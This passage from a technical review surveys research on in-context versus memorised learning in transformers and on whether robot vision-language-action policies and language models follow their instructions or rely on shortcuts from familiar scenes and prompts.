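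Their own remedy is to add the same random number to every angle in an episode, in both the demonstrations and the queries. This amounts to giving the object a new standard position, so the task still makes sense, but the model can no longer memorise the answer. With four equally likely offsets, the demonstrations have to supply two more bits of information. The error fell from 3.74 to 2.34, about the same as with Yin and colleagues' penalty. There is no obvious harmless change of this kind for the medicines.

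### In-context learning without shuffled labels

Language models learn tasks from demonstrations in a prompt, even though nobody shuffles the meanings of words in their training text. This is called in-context learning, and the model works out the answer from the examples without changing its weights. With in-weights learning, the model answers from associations stored in its weights during training.

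Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, looked for the properties of the training data that produce each kind of learning. They trained small 12-layer transformers on sequences of eight Omniglot characters with their labels, followed by a character to label. Each character class kept the same label throughout training. There were two kinds of sequence:

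- In a **bursty** sequence, the query's class appeared three times among the eight examples. Another class also appeared three times, so the most common label did not give the answer away. A model could copy the label of the matching characters or recall it from its weights.
- In a **non-bursty** sequence, the characters were random, so the query's class was usually absent and the model had to recall the label.

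The test of in-context learning used two new classes with four examples each and labelled them 0 and 1 at random, so guessing would be right half the time. The test of in-weights learning used familiar characters with their usual labels but put no example of the query's class in the context.

A higher share of bursty sequences improved in-context learning and weakened in-weights learning. Increasing the number of classes had the same two effects when 90% of the sequences were bursty. In-context learning improved as the number of classes rose from 100 to 1,600, and again at 12,800. The researchers reached 12,800 by rotating and flipping the characters. Some characters look the same after a rotation or flip, so the largest set also contained near-identical images with different labels, which may have contributed to the last gain.

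Because the labels were fixed in these experiments, a model could in principle have memorised every class and ignored the context. Models probably learned to use the context because that was faster to learn. Copying the label of a matching character is one rule that works for all classes, whereas a model has to memorise each class separately. The more classes there are, the less often each one appears and the longer memorising takes. In-context learning also tended to improve when each class contained 20 people's handwriting instead of one repeated image. This fits the explanation, because the variation hampered memorising more than matching.

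Another experiment did make the context necessary. Each class had several possible labels, and the model could learn which one applied only by using the other examples in the sequence. With m equally likely labels, an example of the same class adds log₂ m bits of information about the correct label. More labels per class led to more in-context learning.

Architecture mattered too. Recurrent networks of the same size, trained on the same data, never did better than guessing on the in-context test.

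### Common and rare classes together

In all these experiments each class was equally common, and no model did well at both kinds of learning. Chan, Santoro and colleagues then made some classes much more common than others, so that the xth most common class appeared with a frequency proportional to 1/x^α. This is a Zipfian distribution, and word frequencies in natural languages follow it with α close to 1. The shares in the table come from applying this formula to 12,800 classes.

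| Exponent α | Share of the ten most common classes | What the models learned |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08% | in-context learning only |
| 1 | about 29% | both |
| 2 | about 94% | mostly in-weights learning |

At an exponent of α = 1, the ten most common classes appear often enough for a model to memorise them. The other 71% of the data is spread over 12,790 classes, most of them too rare to memorise within the training run, so copying from the context remains useful. The models did not memorise the rare classes at any exponent. The best exponent may differ for other models and training lengths.

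### Why in-context learning can fade

These models trained for about 500,000 steps. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained models for up to 50 million steps, using only bursty sequences. In-context learning appeared, peaked and then slowly disappeared, while in-weights learning slowly increased. The training loss kept falling throughout, so monitoring it would not have revealed the decline in in-context learning.

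This is surprising, because copying from the context was enough to solve every training sequence. Singh and colleagues suggest that the copying was slightly imperfect. A transformer finds a match with attention, which puts some weight on the wrong examples and so leaves the model slightly uncertain about the label. Any reduction in that uncertainty lowers the log loss, and a memorised label can provide it. In the lamp example, the model kept relying on the fast cue because it left almost no error to learn from, whereas copying leaves a small error that never goes away. Over a very long training run, the slower solution of memorising labels can therefore replace copying.

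With more classes, in-context learning declined more gradually, and a Zipfian distribution with α = 1 delayed the decline. Making the model deeper did not consistently help. L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights, appeared to stop the decline, but those models had little or no in-weights learning. When the penalty applied only to the attention layers, in-context learning still faded. It lasted longer when the penalty applied to the feed-forward layers, where earlier studies had located memorised facts, or to the image encoder. This suggests that memorised answers were displacing the copying mechanism.

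A model can shift from learning from demonstrations to recalling memorised answers only if it can store those answers. The main experiments in *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) give each context its own rule for assigning labels. One training run therefore has about 410 million rules, far too many to memorise, so the paper uses repeating rules to study this shift.

Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, model the process as a choice between two predictors. One recalls the answer from the weights and the other averages the labels in the context, giving more weight to examples similar to the query. For each input, the model comes to use the predictor with the lower expected error on new data. After N encounters with a query, the loss from recall exceeds the best possible loss by roughly

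(C − 1)/2 × ln N / N,

where C is the number of possible labels. With ten labels this is 1.04 after 10 encounters, 0.21 after 100 and 0.03 after 1,000. The context predictor does not improve in this way, because irrelevant examples always get some weight. If four of eight examples are irrelevant, its loss in one of the paper's settings cannot go below about 0.13. So the model should use the context for a query it has seen 100 times and its weights for one it has seen 1,000 times. With enough training, even rare classes reach the second stage.

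Their small transformers behaved as this account predicts. In-context learning faded sooner for common classes than for rare ones, and it did not fade at all when the inputs had enough added noise to make memorising unreliable. The theory does not predict what happens in the case that Singh and colleagues studied, where both strategies can in principle be perfect. In some experiments of that kind, Chan, Chen and colleagues found that in-context learning persisted.

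*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explains the order of events by adding a penalty for complexity. In one of its tasks, a model sees balls drawn from an urn and predicts the next colour. In training, the balls always come from one of D urns. A memorising predictor stores all D urns and works out which one fits the balls so far, while a generalising predictor estimates the proportions from the balls it sees. Both use the context, but only the generalising predictor handles a new urn well.

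Memorising gives a lower training loss but takes a more complex model. Early in training there is little evidence to justify the complexity, so the model favours the simpler predictor. As evidence accumulates, the lower loss outweighs the added complexity. Wurgaft and colleagues expressed this as a formula with three fitted parameters, which predicted their transformers' outputs almost perfectly throughout training. The formula also predicts that the time before a model shifts from generalising to memorising grows faster than in proportion to D. One plausible reason is that each added urn makes memorising more complex and also reduces its advantage, because the stored urns cover the possibilities more densely.

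All these results on fading come from small transformers trained from scratch on artificial tasks. Singh and colleagues suggested that nobody had reported the effect in large language models because natural language has so many rare words. The closest evidence from a real language model comes from Chan, Chen and colleagues, who fine-tuned Gemini Nano 1 (1.8 billion parameters) on eight questions about where particular people live. Before fine-tuning, the model always gave the city stated in the prompt, even an invented one. Afterwards it sometimes gave the memorised city instead. This shows that memorised answers can override the context, but not that in-context learning fades in general during a long training run.

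### Symbol tuning

A prompt for a large language model often specifies the task in more than one way. If the instruction asks for the sentiment of a review and the labels are "positive" and "negative", the model can do the task without the demonstrations. Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*, removed this redundancy by deleting the instructions and replacing the labels with arbitrary symbols such as "foo" and "bar". Only the demonstrations then showed what each symbol meant.

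They fine-tuned Flan-PaLM, a family of models already trained to follow instructions, using about 30,000 symbols and 22 public datasets. The table shows average accuracy before and after symbol tuning on eleven other datasets, where guessing would give 42.4%. The prompts with arbitrary labels used symbols that did not appear in the tuning data.

| Model size | Instructions and meaningful labels | Meaningful labels only | Instructions only | Neither |
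|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 63.9 → 57.6 | 61.6 → 54.3 | 42.4 → 58.2 | 44.2 → 52.8 |
| 62 billion | 74.3 → 75.5 | 70.0 → 70.8 | 57.0 → 71.4 | 50.5 → 60.3 |
| 540 billion | 82.2 → 84.4 | 77.4 → 78.8 | 70.7 → 80.0 | 58.1 → 63.6 |

Symbol tuning helped most when the labels had no meaning of their own. The smallest model became less accurate on ordinary labels, perhaps because it had learned to treat every label as arbitrary. Symbol tuning also helped with tasks unlike any in its training data, such as working out from four examples that a rule removes the last item of a list. On a set of such list tasks, accuracy rose by 18.2 percentage points for the smallest model and 3.6 for the largest.

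Wei and colleagues also tested the models with demonstrations that labelled positive reviews "negative" and negative reviews "positive". Before symbol tuning, the models scored far below guessing because they kept to the usual meanings of the labels. Symbol tuning raised their scores by 26.5 to 34.0 points, but on average only to about the level of guessing, though scores on some datasets were well above it. The tuning therefore made the models rely less on the usual meanings, but did not reliably make them follow demonstrations that contradicted those meanings.

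Later work suggests that the exercises need not be classification tasks. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, had a language model rewrite real documents as short exercises. Each one defines a label, term or rule and asks a question that can be answered only from that definition. They fine-tuned SmolLM2-1.7B, a 1.7-billion-parameter language model, on 57 million tokens of these exercises and compared it with the same model fine-tuned on the original documents. With made-up labels, accuracy was 17.6 points higher on TREC (types of question), 17.2 on DBpedia (encyclopedia topics) and 3.7 on Yahoo (question topics). It was also higher on all three when the prompt swapped the labels' meanings. The exercises contained none of these datasets or their labels. But accuracy fell by a few points on a set of reasoning tasks that also depend on the prompt, so the model had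 learned to follow assigned labels rather than to use prompts better in general.

### Learning from a demonstration or copying it

A model can depend heavily on its demonstrations and still use them badly. Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026), in *Contrast Matters*, studied this by fine-tuning language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on prompts containing up to five solved examples. They varied how they chose these examples. The tasks included translating from English into four languages and writing database queries.

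Models fine-tuned with random examples learned to ignore them. In almost all of the 32 translation tests, their accuracy hardly improved when the prompt contained an example very similar to the query. In those cases, they did worse than models fine-tuned without examples.

Models trained with the most similar examples made better use of close matches but were usually weaker without them, and they sometimes copied demonstrations blindly. When asked to translate "The Iraq Study Group presented its report at 12.00 GMT today" into Tamil, one model returned, word for word, the Tamil sentence from a demonstration about a fire at an Iraqi prison. The two English sentences shared little more than the word "Iraq".

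To measure blind copying, Malu and colleagues put a paraphrase of the query in the prompt and shuffled the translations among the examples. A model that matches inputs should give the translation attached to the paraphrase, even though it is wrong, while a blind copier may give any of the others. The correct translation is among those others, so a model that translates well also gets a higher copying score. But the models trained on similar examples scored highest for copying even though they had learned the least in their weights, so this flaw probably doesn't explain the result.

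Their remedy mixes the contexts during training:

- Half of the prompts contain random examples.
- A quarter contain the most similar examples available.
- A quarter contain one example chosen for its similarity and otherwise random ones.
- In a tenth of the first two kinds, a paraphrase of the query with its correct answer replaces one example.

The resulting models were among the best at every level of similarity. The third kind of prompt includes both relevant and irrelevant examples, so copying one at random would usually fail. Without such prompts, a model could learn to copy whenever the examples look similar overall and to ignore them otherwise. Malu and colleagues argue that this contrast within a prompt separates learning from copying, but their ablation gives that claim little support. Without paraphrases, a plain mixture of random and similar prompts did as well as the full mixture.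 The researchers suggest that the "most similar" examples already varied in similarity, which would supply some contrast. There is better evidence that mixing random prompts, similar prompts and paraphrases helps.

### From copying to composing

Even a model that picks the most relevant demonstration may do no more than copy it. Yang and colleagues designed a crossed test for this with made-up words. Each prompt assigns an ending to each of four properties and then shows three of the four possible combinations:

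- small = -il, big = -or, one = -um, many = -nak
- small, one: gib-il-um
- small, many: vok-il-nak
- big, one: zud-or-um
- big, many: wug-?

Combining the definitions gives "wug-or-nak", while copying the endings of the closest example gives "wug-or-um". The endings change in every prompt, so a model cannot memorise them. As in the code-word dataset, the model needs the input even if it uses the input wrongly.

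Of 17 language models, six clearly favoured the copied answer, eight favoured the correct one and three were in between. Size did not determine which answer a model favoured, since Pythia with 12 billion parameters copied its answer while Qwen3 with 1.7 billion composed the correct one.

Yang and colleagues blocked the model's attention to one part of the prompt at a time to see which part controlled the answer. In OLMo-2-7B, the closest example had a larger effect than the requested property ("many" in this case) early in pretraining, but the property overtook it between 336 and 630 billion tokens. Accuracy did not reveal this shift, because the model only began to beat guessing at choosing among the four combinations at about 1.5 trillion tokens. It could write the answer without being given choices at about 3.6 trillion.

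They then produced the change in SmolLM2-1.7B by continuing its pretraining with 3% of the training text replaced by synthetic documents that define endings and then ask for combinations of them. After 50 million tokens, the probability of the copied answer relative to the correct one had fallen from 0.82 to almost zero, and the model wrote the correct form in 56% of cases. By the end of training, it did so almost every time. Using real passages that define a term and later use it made no difference. Penalising the attention heads that favoured copying, which they tried in a smaller model, made no difference either.

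Practice in applying temporary definitions was enough for the smaller model, which did equally well whether the documents asked for combinations they had not shown or only for ones they had already shown on another word. The same documents brought five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to perfect or near-perfect scores on this test, but gave no overall gain on two other tests of composition, and two of the models got worse on one of them. The definition exercises that had helped with made-up labels did not improve performance on the made-up words.

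## When does a robot follow the instruction rather than the scene?

A robot policy can recall the task that usually goes with a scene instead of using its instruction, just as a language model can recall a memorised answer instead of using its demonstrations. Researchers can find where the data allow this by training a policy without instructions and seeing which tasks it can still do.

### Training without instructions

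Lian and colleagues trained the same vision-language-action model with and without instructions. They tested it on 24 tasks from RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen benchmark, and on four sets of tasks from LIBERO.

| Tasks | Success with instructions | Success without instructions |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa | 47.8% | 44.6% |
| LIBERO Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| LIBERO Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| LIBERO Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
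| LIBERO Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

In the first three LIBERO sets, each scene has only one task, so the image is enough to identify the task. In LIBERO Goal, ten tasks share the same arrangement of objects, such as putting a bowl in a drawer or on a stove. A policy that picked one of the ten at random and always carried it out correctly would succeed 10% of the time, which is almost exactly the success rate without instructions.

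This is strong evidence that the composition of the data determines whether the instruction is necessary. One policy learned all four LIBERO sets together, so the robot, simulator, architecture and training were the same for each set. With instructions, the policy did about as well on LIBERO Goal as on the other sets, so LIBERO Goal was not harder in general.

This comparison is not a controlled experiment, because the sets also differ in their objects and layouts, and LIBERO Goal mixes more kinds of movement, including pushing a plate and turning on a stove. A cleaner test would keep one scene and vary only the number of tasks demonstrated in it. But these other differences would not explain why success fell so close to chance.

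Other models show the same contrast. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested policies without instructions after training them with instructions. OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 83% to 98% of trials on the first three sets, but in only 10.0% on LIBERO Goal. For π0.5, the figures were 57% to 72% and 10.2%. π0 did badly on all four sets, either because it relied more on instructions or because a missing instruction was unfamiliar.

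A policy that reaches 97.4% on LIBERO Goal must be using its instructions, but it may use only part of each one. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) replaced the object names in the instructions with random nouns, and four models still succeeded in 49% to 82% of LIBERO Goal trials. The remaining words, such as "open" or "turn on", were probably enough to identify many of the tasks. When unrelated sentences replaced the instructions, success fell to between 4% and 12%.

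Lian and colleagues also trained the model on BridgeData V2 and Fractal, two varied collections of real robot recordings. Its training loss was 0.13 without instructions and 0.08 with them. They call these losses comparable, although the first is about 60% higher. On SimplerEnv, a simulator modelled on real robot set-ups, the model succeeded in 55.2% of trials with instructions and almost never without them. Instructions therefore mattered much more for these tasks than for the LIBERO sets with one task per scene.

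### Diversity and fragmentation

Many large robot datasets combine smaller ones, each with its own cameras, rooms and tasks. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) studied the largest open collection, Open X-Embodiment, with over a million episodes. Three policies trained on it consistently picked up a coke can when asked to put a spoon on a towel. Both tasks were in the training data, but in different sub-datasets.

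Xing and colleagues compared the first images of the episodes, using features from pretrained vision models. They measured the diversity of a sub-dataset as

1 / (average of e^(−t × d²)),

where d is the distance between the features of two random images and t sets how close two images must be to count as similar. If all the images are identical, the diversity is 1. A similar formula measures the disparity between sub-datasets. Images within each sub-dataset were much less diverse than in ordinary vision datasets, and the sub-datasets formed separate clusters, which the paper calls fragmentation.

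To show why this matters, the paper considers two equally large sub-datasets that share no tasks and no camera viewpoints. Within each one, task and viewpoint are independent. If u is the task and v the viewpoint, then

2 × I(u;v) / (H(u) + H(v)) = 4 / (4 + D),

where D is the sum, in bits, of the uncertainty about the task and about the viewpoint within each sub-dataset. With one task and one viewpoint in each, D is zero and the correlation is complete, at 1. With four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints in each, D is 8 and the correlation falls to one third.

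A model needs the instruction when each sub-dataset contains several tasks, but not when it contains one task seen from several viewpoints. If the viewpoint is the only other clue to the task, four tasks per sub-dataset leave two bits of uncertainty that only the instruction can resolve. With one task and four viewpoints, each viewpoint still identifies the task, though the added viewpoints may make this shortcut harder to learn.

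Xing and colleagues tested these ideas in LIBERO by training on two ranges of viewpoints, each paired with its own set of tasks, then testing with the pairings swapped. Making each sub-dataset more diverse or the two more alike reduced shortcut use. More tasks did not help a policy that received no instructions, which makes sense because it had no other way to identify the task. Increasing the number of viewpoints from two to ten made the results worse when each task had its own viewpoint, and the success rate of MiniVLA, a small vision-language-action model, fell to zero in the swapped tests.

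They also fine-tuned π0 on a real robot with two objects, each filmed from a different viewpoint. The model succeeded in 20% of trials when the viewpoints were swapped, and its shortcut score, based on human judgements of how often it did the wrong task, was 0.6. They then added demonstrations of a third object from both viewpoints. Success rose to 75% and the shortcut score fell to zero, although the training data still showed each original object from only one viewpoint. Generating artificial images of the original demonstrations from the other viewpoint helped less, giving 55% success and a shortcut score of 0.15.

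### New instructions in familiar scenes

Several studies from 2026 test trained policies by giving them new instructions in familiar scenes. In LIBERO-CF, a benchmark by Fang and colleagues, the robot can carry out the new instruction, but the training data contain few or no demonstrations of it in that scene. Fang and colleagues recorded whether the robot touched the requested object or the one from the original task, and which task it completed.

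| Model | Touched requested object | Touched original object | Completed new task | Completed original task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 83.6% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 63.0% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 65.6% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

In one part of the benchmark, removing the original object from the scene raised average success on the new tasks from 20% to 40%. The policies could therefore do some of these tasks, but acted on the familiar object instead when it was present.

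Jiang and colleagues obtained a similar result with objects that the models had all learned to handle in other scenes. When they changed the object named in the instruction, four models went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials in LIBERO Object. On a real robot, two of these models did so in 80.8% and 94.2% of trials. Simple classifiers could still identify the requested object from the models' activations, so the models had encoded the new instruction without acting on it.

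Smaller tests also found policies following the scene rather than the instruction. In *Ground, Guide, Act* (2026), OpenVLA-OFT lifted the original object in 94.0% of episodes and never the requested one. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a policy reached for the original fruit in all ten episodes after the instruction named another. *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (2026) reports that when the layout no longer indicated the target, policies still grasped competently but chose the wrong object more often.

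Familiar scenes can be harder than new ones. In *BEHAVIOR-Spatial Benchmark* (2026), a policy scored 41.6% on held-out tasks but only 16.1% when the layout came from training and the instruction changed, though the two sets of tasks may also differ in difficulty. Marking the target in the image raised the scores to 60.3% and 38.0%, so part of the problem was identifying the right object.

A policy can also respond to the instruction and still choose the wrong object. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared six models by recording where the gripper first closed. When the instruction changed, OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA went to the location of the scene's original task. The three π models usually went to where the requested object had been in training, even though it was now somewhere else. A test can detect this error only if the requested object is not in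 its training location.

Zhang and colleagues then looked at how π0.5 uses its instruction. The instruction can reach the action tokens, which produce the movement, either directly or through the image tokens. In 200 trials with moved objects, π0.5 reached the right object 29 times. Blocking the route through the image tokens reduced this to zero, while blocking the direct route raised it to 64. With objects in their usual places, π0.5 still succeeded 199 times without the direct route, so ordinary tests would not reveal the conflict between the two routes.

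A few demonstrations of alternative tasks can help a robot follow instructions to do them. On a real robot, Fang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 with 20 demonstrations of the main task in each scene and zero, one or two of each alternative. They ran ten trials on each of four alternative tasks. The robot succeeded in 3 of the 40 trials with no demonstrations of the alternatives, 8 with one of each, and 22 with two.

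### Generating alternatives from existing recordings

Glossop, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CAST*, generate such alternatives without recording new demonstrations. They use a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, to propose other things the robot could have done. For a robot that drives around buildings and parks, the method has six steps:

1. Use the robot's path to divide each recording into short segments, and label each segment with one of six commands, such as "turn left" or "go forward".
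2. Train a small policy to follow these commands.
3. Ask the vision-language model to describe what the robot did as an instruction.
4. Choose decision points where one segment ends and another begins. Ask the vision-language model what else the robot could have done there, and which short command would start it. Where the robot turned left, for example, it might have turned right to pass a chair.
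5. Give the small policy the image and the new command, and have it produce the next eight steps of movement.
6. Add the image, the new instruction and the new movement to the training data.

The navigation dataset contains 16,000 recordings and 86,000 alternative movements, so the same image can appear with several instructions that require different movements. But the method does not generate the images the robot would have seen on the other route, so each alternative covers only the first few steps.

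The paper's lemma explains why this should help. Let o be the image, ℓ the full instruction, a the movement and c the short command. Then

I(a;ℓ|o) ≥ H(c|o) − H(c|ℓ,o).

The right-hand side is the amount of information the full instruction gives about the short command once the image is known. If the movement reveals the command, as a left turn reveals "turn left", the instruction must give at least that much information about the movement, again with the image known. The bound is higher when the same image appears with many different commands and each instruction clearly implies one of them.

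If the robot always turned left at a certain corridor junction, the image would determine the command and the bound would be zero. If the data contain left, right and forward equally often, each with a clear instruction, the bound is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If 30% of the instructions are paired with one of the two wrong commands at random, the bound falls to about 0.40 bits, but the instruction is still necessary.

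The generated labels contain many errors. Eleven people checked 440 of them and found about 60% of the descriptions and 70% of the alternatives correct. A common error was a movement that didn't fit the scene, such as an alternative that would have caused a collision.

Glossop and colleagues tested the navigation policy on 27 instructions in three real environments, with five trials per instruction. They describe the improvement both as 27% and as roughly a doubling. Both refer to the same rise in success, from about 26% to 53%, or 27 percentage points. However, the detailed results add up to 68 successes in 135 trials (50%) with the alternatives and 23 in 135 (17%) without them.

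The researchers also tested a robot arm on six tasks with other objects nearby. The policy trained with the alternatives reportedly succeeded in 35 of 60 trials and the one trained without them in 19, again a gain of 27 points. But the first policy's successes on the individual tasks add up to 32, which would make the gain about 22 points. Without the other objects, the first policy succeeded 35 times and the second 32. Most of the benefit therefore appeared where the robot needed the instruction to choose a target. This makes it less likely that the larger amount of training data alone explains the gain.

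### Rewarding actions that reveal the instruction

Lian and colleagues recommend collecting more scenes that allow several tasks as a long-term solution. To make better use of existing data, they propose a training objective that rewards actions from which one could work out the instruction. For an action a, an image v and an instruction ℓ, the objective increases

log [π(a|v,ℓ) / p(a|v)] = log p(ℓ|a,v) − log p(ℓ|v).

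The left side measures how much more likely the instruction makes the action, and the right side measures how much the action helps you guess the instruction. If the scene leaves two equally likely instructions and the action shows which one was given, the value is one bit. If the scene already identifies the instruction, the value is zero.

The model runs twice on each training example, with 64 added tokens that pass information to the network controlling the robot. These tokens have access to only the image in the first pass, and to both the image and the instruction in the second. In both passes, the model learns to predict the recorded action. In the first, it also learns to predict the instruction from the image and the added tokens. Only the second pass runs when the robot is in use.

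The implementation does not quite match the theory. The added tokens in the first pass depend only on the image, so they cannot add any information about the instruction beyond what is in the image. The extra objective may still help the model organise what it learns, but it does not directly reward actions that reveal the instruction.

LangForce raised success on SimplerEnv from 55.2% to 66.5%, a gain of 11.3 points, although the paper's list of contributions gives 8.8. The added tokens alone reached 57.5%, and training both passes without the likelihood-ratio term reached 61.3%, so the term itself contributed about 5 points. On a real robot trained to pick up four vegetables in the same scene, LangForce succeeded in 97 of 120 trials, compared with 71 for the ordinary model. These tests do not show whether LangForce would follow a new instruction in a scene where it had learned only one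 task.

Fang and colleagues adapt classifier-free guidance to strengthen the instruction's effect on the predicted movement while the robot is in use. When a separate model made the prediction without instructions, π0.5's success rate on LIBERO-CF rose from 13.2% to 21.7%. Randomly dropping instructions during training, so that one model could predict movements both with and without them, did much worse. In one part of the benchmark, the robot touched the requested object in 9.5% of trials, compared with 39.3% for the original model. Removing the intended input during training had taught the model to work without it, as with other forms of input dropout.

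### Making the visual cue less useful

In task scrubbing, Gerigk and colleagues change how the model learns from images. They add a small classifier that tries to identify the task from the image features. The classifier learns from its errors in the usual way, but the image-processing part of the network gets the opposite training signal, which changes its features to make the task harder to identify. The total loss is

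action loss + w × task-classification loss,

where w controls how strongly the method discourages features that reveal the task. The image features still contained information about the task after training, because a new classifier could identify it. Gerigk and colleagues suggest that the features kept changing during training, which made them a less convenient guide than the instruction.

They tested this in LIBERO on their two tasks with very different camera angles, and again swapped the angles for the crossed tests. The shortcut rate is the share of crossed trials in which the robot attempted the task that matched the camera angle. The table shows averages over three training runs, before and after task scrubbing.

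| Model | Success in crossed tests | Shortcut rate | Success with familiar pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 10% → 73% | 0% → 0% | 62% → 74% |
| SmolVLA-V1 (older backbone) | 4% → 64% | 45% → 0% | 37% → 66% |
| MiniVLA | 0% → 26% | 100% → 0% | 50% → 44% |
| π0 | 0% → 48% | 99% → 0% | 70% → 69% |
| π0.5 | 0% → 28% | 100% → 28% | 66% → 45% |

Task scrubbing also helped SmolVLA, which never took the shortcut, so scrubbing must also improve performance in some other way. Scrubbing was least reliable for π0.5, where one of the three runs still had a shortcut rate of about 90%.

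Scrubbing also worked on a real robot that had to place a cup on the left or right. In training, both the cup's colour and the background matched the task. In crossed tests, scrubbing raised SmolVLA-V1's success rate from 0% to 100% and SmolVLA's from 47.5% to 92.5%. Each version was trained only once.

These experiments involved only two tasks, and the method needs a task label for every training example. The researchers chose w based on one training run's success in crossed tests. Developers without crossed tests would have no reliable way to set w. LangForce needs neither task labels nor a list of visual cues, but it has no comparable results from crossed tests.

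### The same data can produce different behaviour

Gerigk and colleagues also propose a way to predict shortcut use without running the robot. They average the model's final action activations for each of the two familiar combinations of instruction and camera angle. They then calculate the action margin for a crossed combination:

action margin = (distance to the average with the same instruction − distance to the average with the same camera angle) / distance between the two averages.

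If the first two distances are 3 and 1 and the averages are 4 apart, the margin is 0.5. The margin is positive when the activations are closer to those for the familiar camera angle and negative when they are closer to those for the instruction. Across 21 combinations of model and camera difference, a higher margin strongly predicted more shortcut use (rank correlation 0.83).

The models differed greatly even though they trained on the same examples. Gerigk and colleagues tried different vision-language models as SmolVLA's backbone and kept the rest of the architecture the same. The version with PaliGemma, the backbone that π0 uses, took the shortcut most often. Qwen2.5-VL had the best general benchmark scores, but the policy built on it rarely succeeded and often took the shortcut.

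Earlier training on robot data can also matter. In a RoboTwin test where the background matched the task, SmolVLA never took the shortcut, while a version with the same backbone but an untrained action network took it every time. Xu and colleagues predict this kind of difference in *APT*, arguing that a randomly initialised action network is biased toward learning from vision alone. But π0 and π0.5, which had also learned from large robot datasets, took the shortcut in every trial.

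Gerigk and colleagues traced the shortcut inside the models by blocking attention to one input at a time. Visual information moved the action activations toward the camera cue in early layers. In SmolVLA, information from the instruction moved them back in later layers, but this correction was weak or absent in models that took the shortcut.

Simply making a model attend less to the image did not reliably reproduce this correction. With a penalty on image attention, π0 still took the shortcut in 68% of crossed trials, even though, by the researchers' measure, the instruction had become the main influence on its action activations.

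The choice of backbone matters most when the data allow more than one solution. On LIBERO Goal, where the scene does not identify the task, OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and π0.5 all learned to use the instruction and succeeded in 96% to 98% of trials.

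## Do language models learn to follow instructions, and from the right part of the prompt?

Language models learn to follow instructions mainly through instruction tuning, in which developers fine-tune them on many tasks that each come with a written instruction. Better performance on new tasks suggests that a model has learned to use instructions, but doesn't prove it, because the rest of the prompt may already identify the task, just as a robot can infer what to do from a familiar scene.

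### Training on stripped instructions

Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, tested whether models use instructions by removing most of the instruction. They fine-tuned T5, a language model with 770 million parameters, on 756 tasks and tested it on 119 others. The original prompts contained a definition of the task, two solved examples and the input. The stripped prompts reduced the definition of a classification task to a list of the allowed answers and omitted the definition for other tasks. Models trained and tested with stripped prompts did almost as well as models trained and tested with the originals.

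They also trained models on misleading examples, which had the right format but wrong answers. With up to 50 training examples per task, these models did about as well as models trained on correct examples. With 200 per task, the correct examples gave slightly better results.

Kung and Peng tested what the models had gained from tuning by comparing them with a baseline that picks at random from each classification task's allowed answers.

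| Method | Exactly correct answers |
|---|---|
| T5 without instruction tuning | 12.8% |
| Random guessing among the allowed answers | 42.6% |
| T5 tuned on one example per task | 43% |
| T5 tuned on 200 examples per task | 52% |

The untuned model gave an allowed answer 27% of the time. Tuning on one example per task raised this to 97%, so most of the early improvement could have come from learning the answer format.

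The stripped definitions are a partial-input baseline. They show that a model could do these tasks nearly as well without the full definitions, partly because the two solved examples also indicated the task, but not that a model trained on full definitions ignores them. Kung and Peng also tested Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model tuned on 52,000 varied instructions, and their results suggest that some models do use the full definitions. When they stripped the definitions only at test time, Alpaca's score fell from 44.4 to 34.8 on tasks that require written answers, and from 45.1% to 41.7% on classification.

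Yin, Vig and colleagues (*Did You Read the Instructions?*, 2023) retrained three models on the same collection with different parts of the definitions removed. Their scores measure how much a model's answer overlaps with the reference answer.

| Model | Full definitions | No definitions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART-Large (400 million parameters) | 40.2 | 38.6 | 1.5 |
| T5-Large (770 million) | 47.6 | 43.6 | 4.0 |
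| T5-XL (3 billion) | 53.6 | 44.3 | 9.4 |

The largest model benefited most from the definitions, but it did not need all of their content. A short list of the task's category, domain, type of reasoning and allowed answers gave it a score of 53.2, almost the same as with the full definition. Removing everything about the allowed answers lowered its score to 43.9, slightly below its score with no definition.

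Yin and colleagues also separated the list of labels from the explanation of what each label means. For tasks whose labels had appeared in training, removing the list made no difference, but removing the explanations lowered the score by 13.2 points. These models had therefore learned more than the answer format. The same label can mean different things in different tasks, so a model has to get its meaning from the definition.

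### Instructions that conflict with the usual task

A crossed test gives more direct evidence because it requires something other than the usual answer. In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) gave Qwen3.5 models the same inputs with two different instructions. One asked for the normal answer, and the other asked for an incorrect option, the opposite sentiment or twice the numerical answer. Among the questions a model got right under the normal instruction, the failure rate is the share where it still gave the normal answer under the other instruction.

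| Parameters | Reading comprehension (RACE-M) | Sentiment of film reviews | Arithmetic (MultiArith) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 95.7% | 93.6% | 60.7% |
| 2 billion | 98.0% | 84.1% | 21.5% |
| 4 billion | 80.7% | 36.8% | 19.9% |
| 9 billion | 25.1% | 49.9% | 5.2% |
| 27 billion | 4.2% | 8.6% | 17.7% |

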